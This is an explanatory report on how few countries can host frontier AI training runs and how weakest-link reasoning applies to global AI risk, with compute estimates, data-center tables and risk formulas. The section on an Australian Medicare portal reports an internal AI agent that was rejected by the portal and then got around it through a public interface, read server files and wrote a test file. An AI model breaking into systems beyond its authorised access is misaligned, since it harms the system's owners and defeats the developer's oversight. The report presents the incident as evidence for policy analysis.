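# How few countries can host frontier AI training, and what that means for weakest-link risk

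## What a frontier training run needs, and how its risks cross borders

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their day. Companies train them for months on many thousands of specialised chips, drawing as much electricity as a city. A frontier training run is one close in size to the largest under way at the time, so the threshold rises every year, and few countries have sites that can meet it. The small number matters for safety because AI may carry weakest-link risk, meaning a risk set by the least safe participant, whatever the others do. If one badly supervised run could harm people everywhere, strict rules in one country would not make up for lax ones in another. Whether AI risk works this way is an open question, and the answer may differ from one danger to the next.

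### Training, inference and the size of a run

An AI model of this kind consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training determines their values. The developer's computers feed the model a piece of text, measure the error in its prediction of the next word, and change each parameter slightly to reduce that error. They repeat this over a large part of all the text people have put online. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) for more than 100 days. In a later phase, the developer gives the model tasks and reinforces whatever led to success. Some of those tasks involve tools such as a web browser, so a model can reach the outside world long before its developer releases it.

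Inference means running the finished model for users. A single answer takes little computing power, but a popular service needs many chips to meet demand. The same chips can also train models, and a company can switch a site from inference to training if the network between the chips is fast enough.

The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, calculated that an iPhone 12 would need more than 60,000 years to train GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released in 2023. OpenAI used tens of thousands of computers in a purpose-built data center. GPT-4 is small by now. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 per year since 2010. Compute here means the calculation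 capacity used to train and run models, and by extension the chips that supply it. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that larger numbers of chips account for about 40% of the growth in training compute, longer runs for about 33%, and better chips for the remaining 27%.

Developers prefer to put those chips in one building or campus, or in a few sites with very fast connections between them. They divide each step of the calculation among all the chips, which must pool their results before the next step can begin, so a slow connection leaves expensive hardware idle. The power has to be supplied in the same place. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle, have more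 than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4, and cost $32 billion. The record for power capacity in a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that, if the trends of early 2025 continue, the leading machine of 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and require 9 gigawatts. The actual figures could be higher or lower, but few national power grids could quickly supply a single customer of that size.

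AI chips differ in computing power, so analysts convert chip counts to H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that was most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The conversion uses specifications on paper, and real performance can fall short of them. A data center draws roughly twice the power of the chips inside it, according to Epoch AI.

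FLOP counts the total operations in a training run, while H100e measures how fast a site can perform them. An H100 performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, so a site with 100,000 H100e running at peak for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Actual runs achieve only part of the peak rate, so the true total would be well below this. A threshold in FLOP does not translate directly into a list of sites, because a site with half the chips can reach the same total in twice the time.

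### Who trains at the frontier

The five companies with the most compute for frontier work are all American. The estimates in the table come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and Epoch AI calls them more tentative than its usual data.

| Developer | Home country | Compute at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | about 1.7 million H100e |
| Anthropic | United States | probably 1 million H100e or more |
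| Google DeepMind | United States (Google) | probably under half of Google's roughly 4 million H100e in operation |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | United States | part of the 2.3 million H100e that Meta owned |
| xAI | United States | 600,000 to 700,000 H100e |

The OpenAI figure is the most reliable because the company disclosed its capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e. Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic relies partly on an internal memo by OpenAI, a rival. The ranking has probably changed since. Outside forecasts gave OpenAI and Anthropic 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, and xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, has leased much of its capacity to Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon may also have large frontier efforts, but little information about them is public.

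The developers closest behind the American ones are in China. Of the notable AI models of 2025, Stanford HAI attributes 50 to the United States, 30 to China, 5 to South Korea, and one each to Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Alibaba alone produced 11, more than any company except OpenAI and Google, and DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai are also on the list. "Notable" is a looser test than "frontier", since a model can qualify through citations or historical significance. Some Chinese developers nonetheless claim parity with American ones. In July 2026, an expert reaction on Scimex, an Australasian science news site, noted Moonshot's claim that its Kimi K3 model outperforms American competitors.

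Chinese companies train models close to the frontier in quality, but probably with much smaller machines. According to a November 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. American developers no longer report their training compute, so the gap in individual runs is hard to verify.

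Epoch AI estimates that these five companies together had access to less than half of global AI compute at the end of 2025. Cloud services, recommender systems and smaller developers used the rest. A list of the companies that train frontier models today is therefore a poor guide to where someone could train one.

### Host, home and supplier states

A country can be involved in a training run in three ways. The host state is the country where the data center is located. The home state is the country whose law governs the company that trains the model or operates the site. A supplier state is one whose chips, memory or chipmaking machines are essential to the site.

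Colossus 1, the older of the two xAI sites in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how these roles can be split between countries even when a site looks domestic. The site holds about 300,000 H100e. xAI built it for its own models, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of it. The United States is the host state and the home state of both the company that owns the site and the company that uses it. But according to Stanford HAI, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Although TSMC's American expansion began to operate in 2025, Taiwan remains a supplier state for nearly every large site in the world.

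The host state and the home state can also be different countries. In 2024, as IFP noted at the time, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, to build AI data centers in the region. If an American developer trained a model at one of these sites, the Emirates would be the host state and the United States would be the developer's home state. If G42 operated the data center, the Emirates would also be the operator's home state. The investment alone is not evidence that anyone trains frontier models there.

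Remote access also lets developers rent computing power over a network from a data center in another country. The engineers who start and stop a training run may therefore work in a country that has neither the chips nor the building.

In weakest-link risk, a link is a country, or a site under its authority, where a failure of supervision could by itself cause global harm. This excludes Taiwan's chip factories. Taiwan could withhold chips from every developer on the list, but poor supervision of the factories would not produce a dangerous model unless someone elsewhere trained one. A country with an active AI industry but no large data center may still be the home state of a developer that rents compute abroad, in which case the country's law matters more than its territory. Hosting is the most visible sign of a link, and most counts start there.

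### An American agent in an Australian portal

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into an Australian government website. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, and this one had access to the internet. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament.

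OpenAI had assigned an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, run by Services Australia, but the portal rejected its requests. The agent got around this by sending instructions through the public reporting interface, which the server carried out without requiring an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

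OpenAI did not notice the breach at the time. Its security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the event. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff found it the next afternoon. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* describes the activity as both a training exercise and an evaluation, so the stage is uncertain. The agent was still internal, however, so restrictions on selling or releasing the model would have come too late to prevent the breach.

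The breach did little damage. Defence Minister Richard Marles said the portal held only aggregated data on healthcare use, with no individual claims, bank details or medical histories (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had deleted data or kept a way back in. Ordinary hackers did far more harm in the 2022 breach of the Australian insurer Medibank, which exposed personal and health claims data of about 9.7 million current and former customers. Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk nevertheless called the Medicare breach a significant escalation compared with other recent incidents.

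The case is limited evidence about weakest-link risk. It shows that a lapse of supervision at a company in one country can affect another country that had no part in the run and no warning of it, but not that such a lapse could cause global harm, as the weakest-link idea assumes. The breach also needed a second failure, a vulnerable server in Australia, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted to know why government systems had not detected the intrusion. Better Australian defences might have prevented it. Harm of this kind depends on the target as well as the source, and a pure weakest-link account omits the target.

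The Australian government had no say over the run. The home state was the United States, but it is less clear where the servers were and therefore which country was the host state. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to tell an affected country about a breach, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Australia now plans to make such reports mandatory and set up an AI regulator through legislation due in 2027. A parliamentary committee went further and proposed that companies wanting to train models in Australia be required to give security agencies early access to them, as Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported. That requirement would give the government leverage over runs in Australia,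 but it would not apply to companies that train elsewhere. OpenAI says its staff can now stop training when a model misuses internet access, but that is a promise by the company alone.

Most governments are in Australia's position. Their safety depends on how the few countries with authority over frontier runs supervise them, so it matters how many of these links there are. That number may change, since a Gulf state that opens a large site full of American-designed chips may become a new link, though the site may also remain under American control in practice. It is also unclear whether having few links makes cooperation easier. A handful of governments can negotiate together, but if two of them are rivals and each can ruin the result, cooperation may be no easier than it would be among many.

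## Deciding how national safety efforts combine into one global risk

Few countries can host a frontier training run, but the danger posed by the least careful one depends on how all their safety efforts combine. If ten neighbours pay into a fund for a new roof, the quality of the roof depends on the total, so one who pays little makes little difference. If they share a front door, one resident who keeps leaving it open can let in a burglar however careful the other nine are. AI safety includes problems of both kinds, and knowing how many countries can host training helps with only some of them.

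### Sum, minimum and maximum

A public good, such as clean air, is something that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from enjoying. Economists long assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of what each member of a community contributed. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) questioned this and described two other rules, under which only the smallest contribution counts or only the largest. In the formulas below, xᵢ is the contribution of person or country i, and X is the amount that everyone enjoys.

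| Type of good | Formula | Everyday example | X if three people contribute 2, 5 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Neighbours pay into a fund for a shared roof | 16 |
| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, …, xₙ) | Residents share a front door that any of them can leave open | 2 |
| Best shot | X = max(x₁, …, xₙ) | A passenger falls ill on a plane and the best doctor on board treats them | 9 |

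If the largest contributor raises its effort from 9 to 12, the additive total rises to 19 and the best shot to 12, but the weakest link stays at 2. Hirshleifer compared the minimum rule to a chain in which each person is responsible for one link and so has a veto over the result. Best-shot goods tend to arise when anyone's effort might win a single prize of overwhelming importance.

Most real problems fall between the pure cases. Hirshleifer (1985) called the minimum rule an extreme case, and Richard Cornes, Todd Sandler and other economists went on to study intermediate ones. In a "weaker-link" problem, the smallest contribution counts most, but effort above it still helps, with diminishing returns. *Introductions of Invasive Species* (Burnett 2006) models the prevention of invasive species this way. Strict checks at one country's ports help even if its neighbour's are lax, though less than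 they would if both were strict. In a "better-shot" problem, the largest contribution counts most, but smaller ones still help a little. This literature also suggests that the members with most to lose can benefit from giving the weakest one money or equipment.

Scott Barrett, another economist, applied the types to states in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). A single capable country could deflect an asteroid for everyone, while polio can spread again from the last country that fails to vaccinate. Slowing climate change depends on the combined efforts of all states, so very small emitters hardly affect it; a review of the book gives Monaco and Montenegro as examples. Barrett also adds two categories that concern agreement rather than the size of contributions. Under mutual restraint, states agree on what they should not do, and under coordination, they agree on a common standard, as they did for time.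 A treaty banning training runs above a certain size would be a case of mutual restraint, and one powerful country could defeat its purpose by ignoring it.

### How the rule changes what each country does

How contributions combine also affects how hard each party tries. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* gives a simple model, written with computer security in mind. Each party i chooses an effort xᵢ, at a cost of cᵢ per unit, and gains vᵢ if the system holds. The chance that the system holds, P(F), rises with F, the combined effort under one of the three rules. Party i therefore chooses the xᵢ that maximizes P(F)·vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ.

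When F is the sum, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, v/c, makes all the effort and the others free-ride. When F is the minimum, no party gains anything by exceeding the lowest effort, and each will match that effort only as far as its own v/c makes worthwhile, so the party with the lowest v/c sets the level for everyone. In AI, this could be a country that fears a catastrophe less than others do, or one that would give up more by slowing its developers down.

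Free riding is a smaller problem under the minimum rule, because a country that relaxes its efforts lowers its own protection too. Hirshleifer concluded that communities tend to underprovide weakest-link goods much less than additive ones, and best-shot goods more. Experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this prediction. Hirshleifer thought it explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on everyone doing their duty.

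The minimum rule, however, can also leave every party doing too little. Any common level of effort up to a certain ceiling is stable, including zero, because no party has a reason to do more than the others. Varian shows that if one party moves first and the other can see what it did, they end up at the highest of these levels. For AI, this supports letting rivals see each other's precautions. Varian also finds that making parties pay for the damage when a weakest-link system fails is not enough. A court has to set a level of due care and charge only those who fell short of it. The closest international equivalent would be a common minimum standard for frontier training runs.

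In Varian's model, adding parties to a weakest-link system makes it less reliable if some parties find taking care more burdensome than others do, because a larger group is more likely to include one that finds it especially burdensome. If the parties are identical, adding more does not change reliability, so a new host state as careful as the existing ones would not increase the risk.

### Sorting AI safety by type

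Blomquist, Siegel and 14 colleagues from institutions in Britain, the United States, China and elsewhere applied the three types to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025). They argue that markets may supply too little safety because a company pays for its own precautions while everyone benefits. They treat safety as a mixture of goods that need different remedies.

One analysis treats basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction that develops or deploys AI as a weakest-link problem, comparing them to disease surveillance, since an outbreak in one place can cross borders. Including deployment makes this category very wide, because almost every country uses AI. The weakest-link argument is more convincing for two narrower dangers, runaway models and stolen ones. If a model escaped its developer's control and copied itself to computers elsewhere, strict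 supervision at other companies would not bring it back. A thief who wanted a dangerous model would look for the least protected site that held one, so theft comes very close to following the minimum rule. Only sites with a sufficiently dangerous model count, so a careless country with small data centers does not lower the minimum.

Safety research is mostly a best-shot problem, because once one laboratory finds a method that works, the others can copy it. The examples Blomquist and colleagues suggest are formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, and techniques that make models more robust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) extends the argument to rivals, because some safety advances offer little competitive edge. It proposes that they cooperate on certain verification mechanisms, risk-management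 standards and risk evaluations, as Boeing and Airbus already do on aviation safety information.

Discovering a safety method is best shot, but using it is not, because a developer that ignores a technique all the others have adopted has models as dangerous as before. Some laboratories may also be unwilling to publish because of what Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". Better tools for interpreting a model's inner workings, for example, could help supervisors but also help someone build a more capable and riskier system. The paper separates work that a developer can share with little danger, such as testing protocols, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms, from work closely tied to capability, such as research on aligning models with human intentions.

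The paper's example of an additive problem is the joint development of safety assessment standards, which it compares with the regulation of chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damage the ozone layer. This example is not clearly additive, because the paper also warns that developers may move to places with lighter rules. If one lax country can attract most of the dangerous work, the problem is closer to a weakest link. Harms that grow with volume are better examples. Emissions from power stations that supply data centers add up across countries, as do losses from AI-assisted fraud. Cutting them in the countries with the most activity helps a great deal, whatever a small country does.

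Blomquist and colleagues advocate no specific policy and leave the central empirical question open. In their research agenda, they ask which minimum safety requirements every country must guarantee to prevent catastrophic accidents or misuse, and how far the public-good framing has driven collective action. They cover the sorting into types in one short passage and do not estimate how much of the risk belongs to each. They also warn that the public-good framing, by calling safety everyone's responsibility, could weaken the accountability of the few developers and states that have most control over it.

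### When a weak country is a true weakest link

A country is a true weakest link only if the harm would be global, one failure would be enough to cause it, and nobody else could repair it. Each condition rules out some of the dangers that people call weakest-link risks.

AI-related harm can cross a border without reaching everyone, though writers on AI treaties often assume that it is global. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), for example, argues for international collaboration because AI-related harms cannot be contained within jurisdictional boundaries. The Medicare breach in Australia crossed a border, but its damage stayed small and local. An engineered pandemic would probably reach everyone, whereas an attack on one country's power grid would not.

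The condition that a single failure must be enough to cause a catastrophe is also stricter than it sounds. The Medicare breach took two failures, so it would not meet this condition. If a catastrophe needs two independent failures, each with a 1% chance, its probability is 0.01%, compared with about 2% if either failure alone were enough.

The condition about repair is the most disputed, because a strong defender may be able to offset a weak country. Varian's paper also models this case, with a defender and an attacker who each choose how much effort to make. The chance that the system holds depends on the difference between their efforts. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter him. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can and the attacker keeps trying. Countries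 with secure software, good disease surveillance and fast vaccine production might therefore be safe from lapses abroad. Blomquist and colleagues note that a state with enough resources may supply a public good in its own interest, whatever others contribute.

One reply is that countries and companies will build too little defence. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that frontier developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect the capacity to coordinate a response when prevention fails. Mengesha attributes this to incentives, because the benefits of investing in robustness are spread widely while the costs fall on a few. A defence that protects the whole world, such as a vaccine that every country can copy, is a best-shot good, the type Hirshleifer expected communities to underprovide most. Countries like Australia would remain exposed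 if a defence protected only its owner.

The objection is strongest for cyberattacks, where victims can often patch software and restore data. It is weaker for a pathogen that is already spreading or a model running in many hidden copies. After the hack of the AI company Hugging Face, Rogoff (2026) wrote in *The AI arms race is putting safety last* that winning the race would matter little if it created "hazards that no country can contain". He was warning about the future, and the hack does not show that such hazards exist yet.

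### The risk formula

For dangers that do meet the conditions, an analyst can combine the sites in one formula. Let pⱼ be the chance that site j causes a global catastrophe in a given year. The chance that it does not is 1 − pⱼ. If the sites fail independently, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is the product of these terms, (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). The chance of at least one catastrophe is whatever remains:

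P = 1 − Π(1 − pⱼ)

The symbol Π means the product of the terms for all the sites. The figures in the table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Invented case | Calculation | P |
|---|---|---|
| Two sites at 1% | 1 − 0.99² | 2.0% |
| Three sites at 1% | 1 − 0.99³ | 3.0% |
| Ten sites at 1% | 1 − 0.99¹⁰ | 9.6% |
| Two sites at 1% and one at 10% | 1 − 0.99² × 0.90 | 11.8% |
| Two sites at 0% and one at 10% | 1 − 0.90 | 10.0% |

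Adding one lax site to two careful ones raises the total risk more than adding eight careful ones would. With the lax site included, making the other two perfectly safe would cut the total only from 11.8% to 10.0%, while raising the lax site to the careful sites' current standard would cut it to 3.0%.

The formula differs slightly from the minimum rule. P always lies between the largest single pⱼ and the sum of them all, here between 10% and 12%. When one site is far worse than the rest, it accounts for most of the total, and the weakest-link description is a good approximation. When the sites are about equally careful, P is close to the sum, so it grows with the number of sites. Ten identical sites are therefore more dangerous than two here, but not in Varian's model, where the weakest site alone determines whether the system fails, as if a thief chose where to break in. Accidents can happen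 at any site, so each extra site adds to the risk.

Removing one percentage point of risk at the lax site lowers the global risk P by almost a full point, and removing one at a careful site lowers it by about 0.9 points, so the benefit is similar. The lax site still deserves priority because it has more risk to remove, and probably also because it hasn't yet taken the easy precautions.

A site's pⱼ depends in turn on what happens there. Suppose each training run of a certain kind has a 0.5% chance of ending in catastrophe, another invented figure. A single country that hosts 20 such runs in a year creates a 9.5% risk, while five countries that host one run each create a combined risk of 2.5%. Someone who only counted host countries would wrongly conclude that the second case is riskier.

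Supervision lowers the risk of each run. If one run in ten would cause a catastrophe without intervention, and supervisors miss the danger one time in ten, supervision cuts the risk from 10% to 1%. Outside defenders can reduce the risk further. If they could stop half of all catastrophes after the failure, the 11.8% in the table would fall to about 5.9%. A site used only for inference adds no training risk, although thieves could still steal a model from it and its owner might later switch to training. Where several governments can stop the same run, the analyst should count the run once and estimate the chance that all of them would fail to act.

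The formula also assumes that sites fail independently and that their risks stay fixed. If every site used the same faulty monitoring software, their failures would tend to coincide. For the same individual risks, this would make at least one catastrophe slightly less likely, but the faulty software would also raise the risk at every site. Competition is a greater worry. If the lax site's arrival led the two careful sites to cut their testing, raising their risk from 1% to 3% each, the total would reach 15.3%. The combined risk also grows over time, reaching about 18% over ten years for two sites at 1% a year each.

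### Well-meaning developers and the unilateralist's curse

A high pⱼ need not come from carelessness. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) derive a formula of the same form for agents who all want the common good. They suppose that each of N agents can undertake some initiative alone, and that its true value, V, is negative. Each agent estimates V with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If each has a probability p of wrongly going ahead, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is the risk formula with every pⱼ equal to p.

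The probability that at least one agent wrongly goes ahead grows quickly with the number of agents, because the most optimistic agent decides for everyone. If the action's true value V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the probability is about 16% for one agent, 29% for two, 50% for four and 82% for ten. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains the related "winner's curse" in auctions, where every other participant may think the winner paid too much. One of the historical cases in Bostrom and colleagues is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so and had not, and rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

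Frontier training fits the pattern if several developers each judge for themselves whether a risky run is worth it. The relevant count is then the number of independent decision-makers. Ten companies in one country count as ten if each chooses freely, but a government that decides for all the sites on its territory counts as one. The model leaves out developers' commercial reasons to proceed, which would tend to raise p. It also assumes independent errors, but developers who relied on the same safety evaluations would be more likely to be right or wrong together.

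The same mathematics applies, with the sign reversed, when any one agent can block a project that needs everyone. Bostrom and colleagues' example is a treaty that takes effect only if all signatories ratify it. A pause in training that works only if every host state joins has the same form, so a single government that underrates the danger can prevent it.

One proposed remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which agents become less willing to act alone. They can share data and reasoning before deciding. If they cannot communicate, each can allow for possibly being the most optimistic of the group and require a higher estimated value before acting. In one version of the model, a single agent should act on any positive estimate, but with two agents each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1.

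*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle of conformity. In their model, having more actors also does no harm when the initiative is good, because someone is then very likely to undertake it even if others are too cautious. This favours many independent attempts at safety research, where one success can serve everyone. For a dangerous training run, the argument for conformity depends largely on whether others can undo a mistake. If they can, the curse still applies but is milder, and the main loss is the resources spent on fixing the mistake.

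## Counting the countries that can host a frontier training run

To count host countries, an analyst chooses a size of training run and lists the countries with a working site that could complete it. The count depends more on the size chosen than on any dispute over the data. Researchers have found sites big enough for the largest known run of 2025 in only two countries. For a run one fiftieth of that size, the count is at least five countries and probably many more. It may be only one for the likely largest run of late 2026.

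### From FLOP to chips

Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a single run, as of September 2025, was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer that wanted to finish such a run in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would need chips that together perform about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations every second:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁹

Chips in a real run spend part of their time waiting for data, and some of them fail. If they average 35% of peak, the site needs a peak speed of about 1.65 × 10²⁰ operations per second:

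5.8 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 0.35 ≈ 1.65 × 10²⁰

How many chips this takes depends on the number format. A chip can store each number in 8, 16 or 32 bits, and more bits give more precision but less speed. An H100's peak on 16-bit numbers is about 10¹⁵ operations per second, half its 8-bit speed. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, developers have moved from 32-bit to 16-bit training and only partly to 8-bit, so the 16-bit speed is more realistic. At that speed, the run needs about 170,000 H100e, or half as many if it used 8-bit numbers throughout.

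An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and doubling that to cover the rest of the data center gives about 230 megawatts for the site. xAI's Colossus used slightly more per chip in March 2025, at 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips. Newer American chips do the same work with less electricity, and Chinese chips need more. Figures in Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) imply that the computing equipment at that Malaysian site needs about 0.8 kilowatts per H100e, while those in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) imply about 2.1 kilowatts. The run would therefore take roughly 140 megawatts in Malaysia and 360 at Horinger, before cooling. Judging sites by electricity supply alone would overrate those in China.

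The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of that size needs only about 3,300 H100e and 5 megawatts, one-fiftieth of what the larger run needs. A single ordinary data center can supply that.

The largest run has almost certainly grown since September 2025, but without published figures an analyst has to extrapolate. At the long-run growth rate of 4.1 times a year, it would have reached about 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026 and needed about 870,000 H100e. The largest single site grew at a similar pace, from about 300,000 H100e in September 2025, according to a table Epoch AI published in June 2026, to 1,475,000 by the end of November 2026. The extrapolation could still be far off, because developers can spend compute on several medium-sized runs instead of one very large one.

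The number of chips required also depends on the assumed training time and efficiency. A developer willing to wait 200 days would need only 83,000 H100e for the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and one that instead averaged 50% of peak would need about 116,000.

### The sites that Epoch AI has located

Epoch AI runs a public database of large AI data centers, which covered 99 sites at the end of November 2026. Its researchers find candidates in company announcements, permits and queues for grid connections, then confirm construction with satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes what they look for: rectangular cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators along the building, and a substation nearby. They use the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the chips can draw, then use that figure and the likely type of chip to estimate the computing power.

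The database counts buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one data center if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network joins them. A site's total is therefore the most that a single training run there could use. The June 2026 edition covered only about 26% of the world's AI compute (Cottier 2026, *Largest AI Data Center*).

The table gives Epoch AI's latest estimate for the largest located site in each country outside the United States, with a second site for China and the world's largest for comparison.

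| Site | Country | Working capacity (H100e) | Projected capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | United States | 1,475,000 | – |
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | 584,000 | no further growth |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | China | 123,000 | 388,000 in September 2027 |
| Oracle Batam | Indonesia | 84,000 | no further growth |
| Huawei Horinger | China | 81,000 | 141,000 in February 2028 |
| Start Campus Sines | Portugal | 32,000 | 470,000 in September 2027 |
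| Stargate UAE | United Arab Emirates | none, under construction | 2,021,000 in early 2028 |

The United States has many sites above the threshold of 170,000 H100e. The world's five largest sites by compute are all American, and 13 American sites already held 200,000 H100e or more in the June table. These 13 sites count as one host country, but each enters the risk formula separately.

Malaysia is the only other country with a located site above the bar, and its place on the list looks fairly secure. The operator, DayOne, reported 390 megawatts in service in the state of Johor at the end of January 2026. Most of that was at Nusajaya, which Epoch AI put at 282,000 H100e from that month. The present figure of 584,000 is less certain because it includes the final four buildings, which Epoch AI last observed in April, when they were almost finished. Epoch AI dated their opening to 2 October by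 allowing three months to complete construction and another three to reach full capacity. Even if those buildings are still empty, Malaysia stays above 170,000.

Epoch AI does not know who owns the chips at Nusajaya. Malaysia is clearly the host state, but the home state of any developer that trains there is unknown. No public evidence shows that anyone has used the whole site for one run. A site that rents its chips to many customers could host a frontier run only if one customer took a large share of them, about 30% at Nusajaya, for more than three months.

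Indonesia and Portugal fall below the bar. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026) gives the Indonesian site 72 megawatts of computing equipment, owned by the American company Oracle. The run would take about 200 days there. In Portugal, Microsoft uses a site at Sines with 32,000 H100e, where the run would take nearly a year and a half. Both sites have far more than the 3,300 H100e needed for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

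If construction stays on schedule, China and Portugal will each have a site above 170,000 H100e by the autumn of 2027. The United Arab Emirates will probably join them, though its Stargate site was still under construction on 18 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026). That would bring the number of host countries to five if the threshold stays fixed, but the largest runs will probably be bigger by then.

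Announcements deserve much less weight. A list of planned systems that Epoch AI compiled in May 2025 included sites of a gigawatt or more in France, India, Saudi Arabia and South Korea. The compute figures for several are rough guesses based on the stated power supply and completion year, and the South Korean entry, for up to 3 gigawatts in 2028, relies on a newspaper report of what the plan's backers envisioned. Some plans would not add a country to the count. Malaysia already counts, and eWeek's *OpenAI Expands in Malaysia* reported that OpenAI has agreed to take capacity at two sites that the company Firmus plans there.

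### National shares of the world's compute

Because the database of sites has large gaps, it helps to compare it with estimates of each country's share of the world's compute. Researchers have made these estimates in several ways.

| Source | Method | Result | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Public reports of about 500 individual systems, to early 2025 | US 75%, China 15% | Covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity |
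| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Customs records and domestic chip production since 2022 | US 72%, China about 10% | Chips that cross borders unrecorded |
| Xie and colleagues, November 2026 | Inventory of data center buildings, measured by power | US 67% in 2024 | Sites with no public evidence of AI use |

Konstantin Pilz and three co-authors built the data for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* from company announcements, web searches and existing lists of supercomputers. They left out any system with less than 1% of the performance of the leading one at the time. They believe the national shares are broadly representative despite the dataset's low coverage, and that it includes about half the systems used for the 25 largest training runs. Google's sites are a known gap, because the company uses its own chips internally and publishes little about where they are.

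Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a customs-based estimate that, since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Because the estimate counts trade rather than buildings, it includes chips at sites that nobody has announced. It doesn't show whether a country's chips are in one large hall or a hundred small ones, and only a large concentration can host a frontier run. Trade records also contradict each other. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Chips that a customs office logs as arriving in one country may be running in another.

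Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, started with individual data centers because they needed to know where each one drew its power to estimate greenhouse gas emissions. They compiled a list of 9,946 data centers of all kinds from almost 15,000 web pages, but only 181 had solid public evidence of AI use. They trained a statistical model on the physical features of those 181 sites, such as power per rack and liquid cooling, and used it to find similar ones. Sites without evidence stayed "unresolved" rather than being counted as non-AI. The study identified 13.8 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide in 2024, including 9.2 in the United States, and projects a US share of 73% for 2030.

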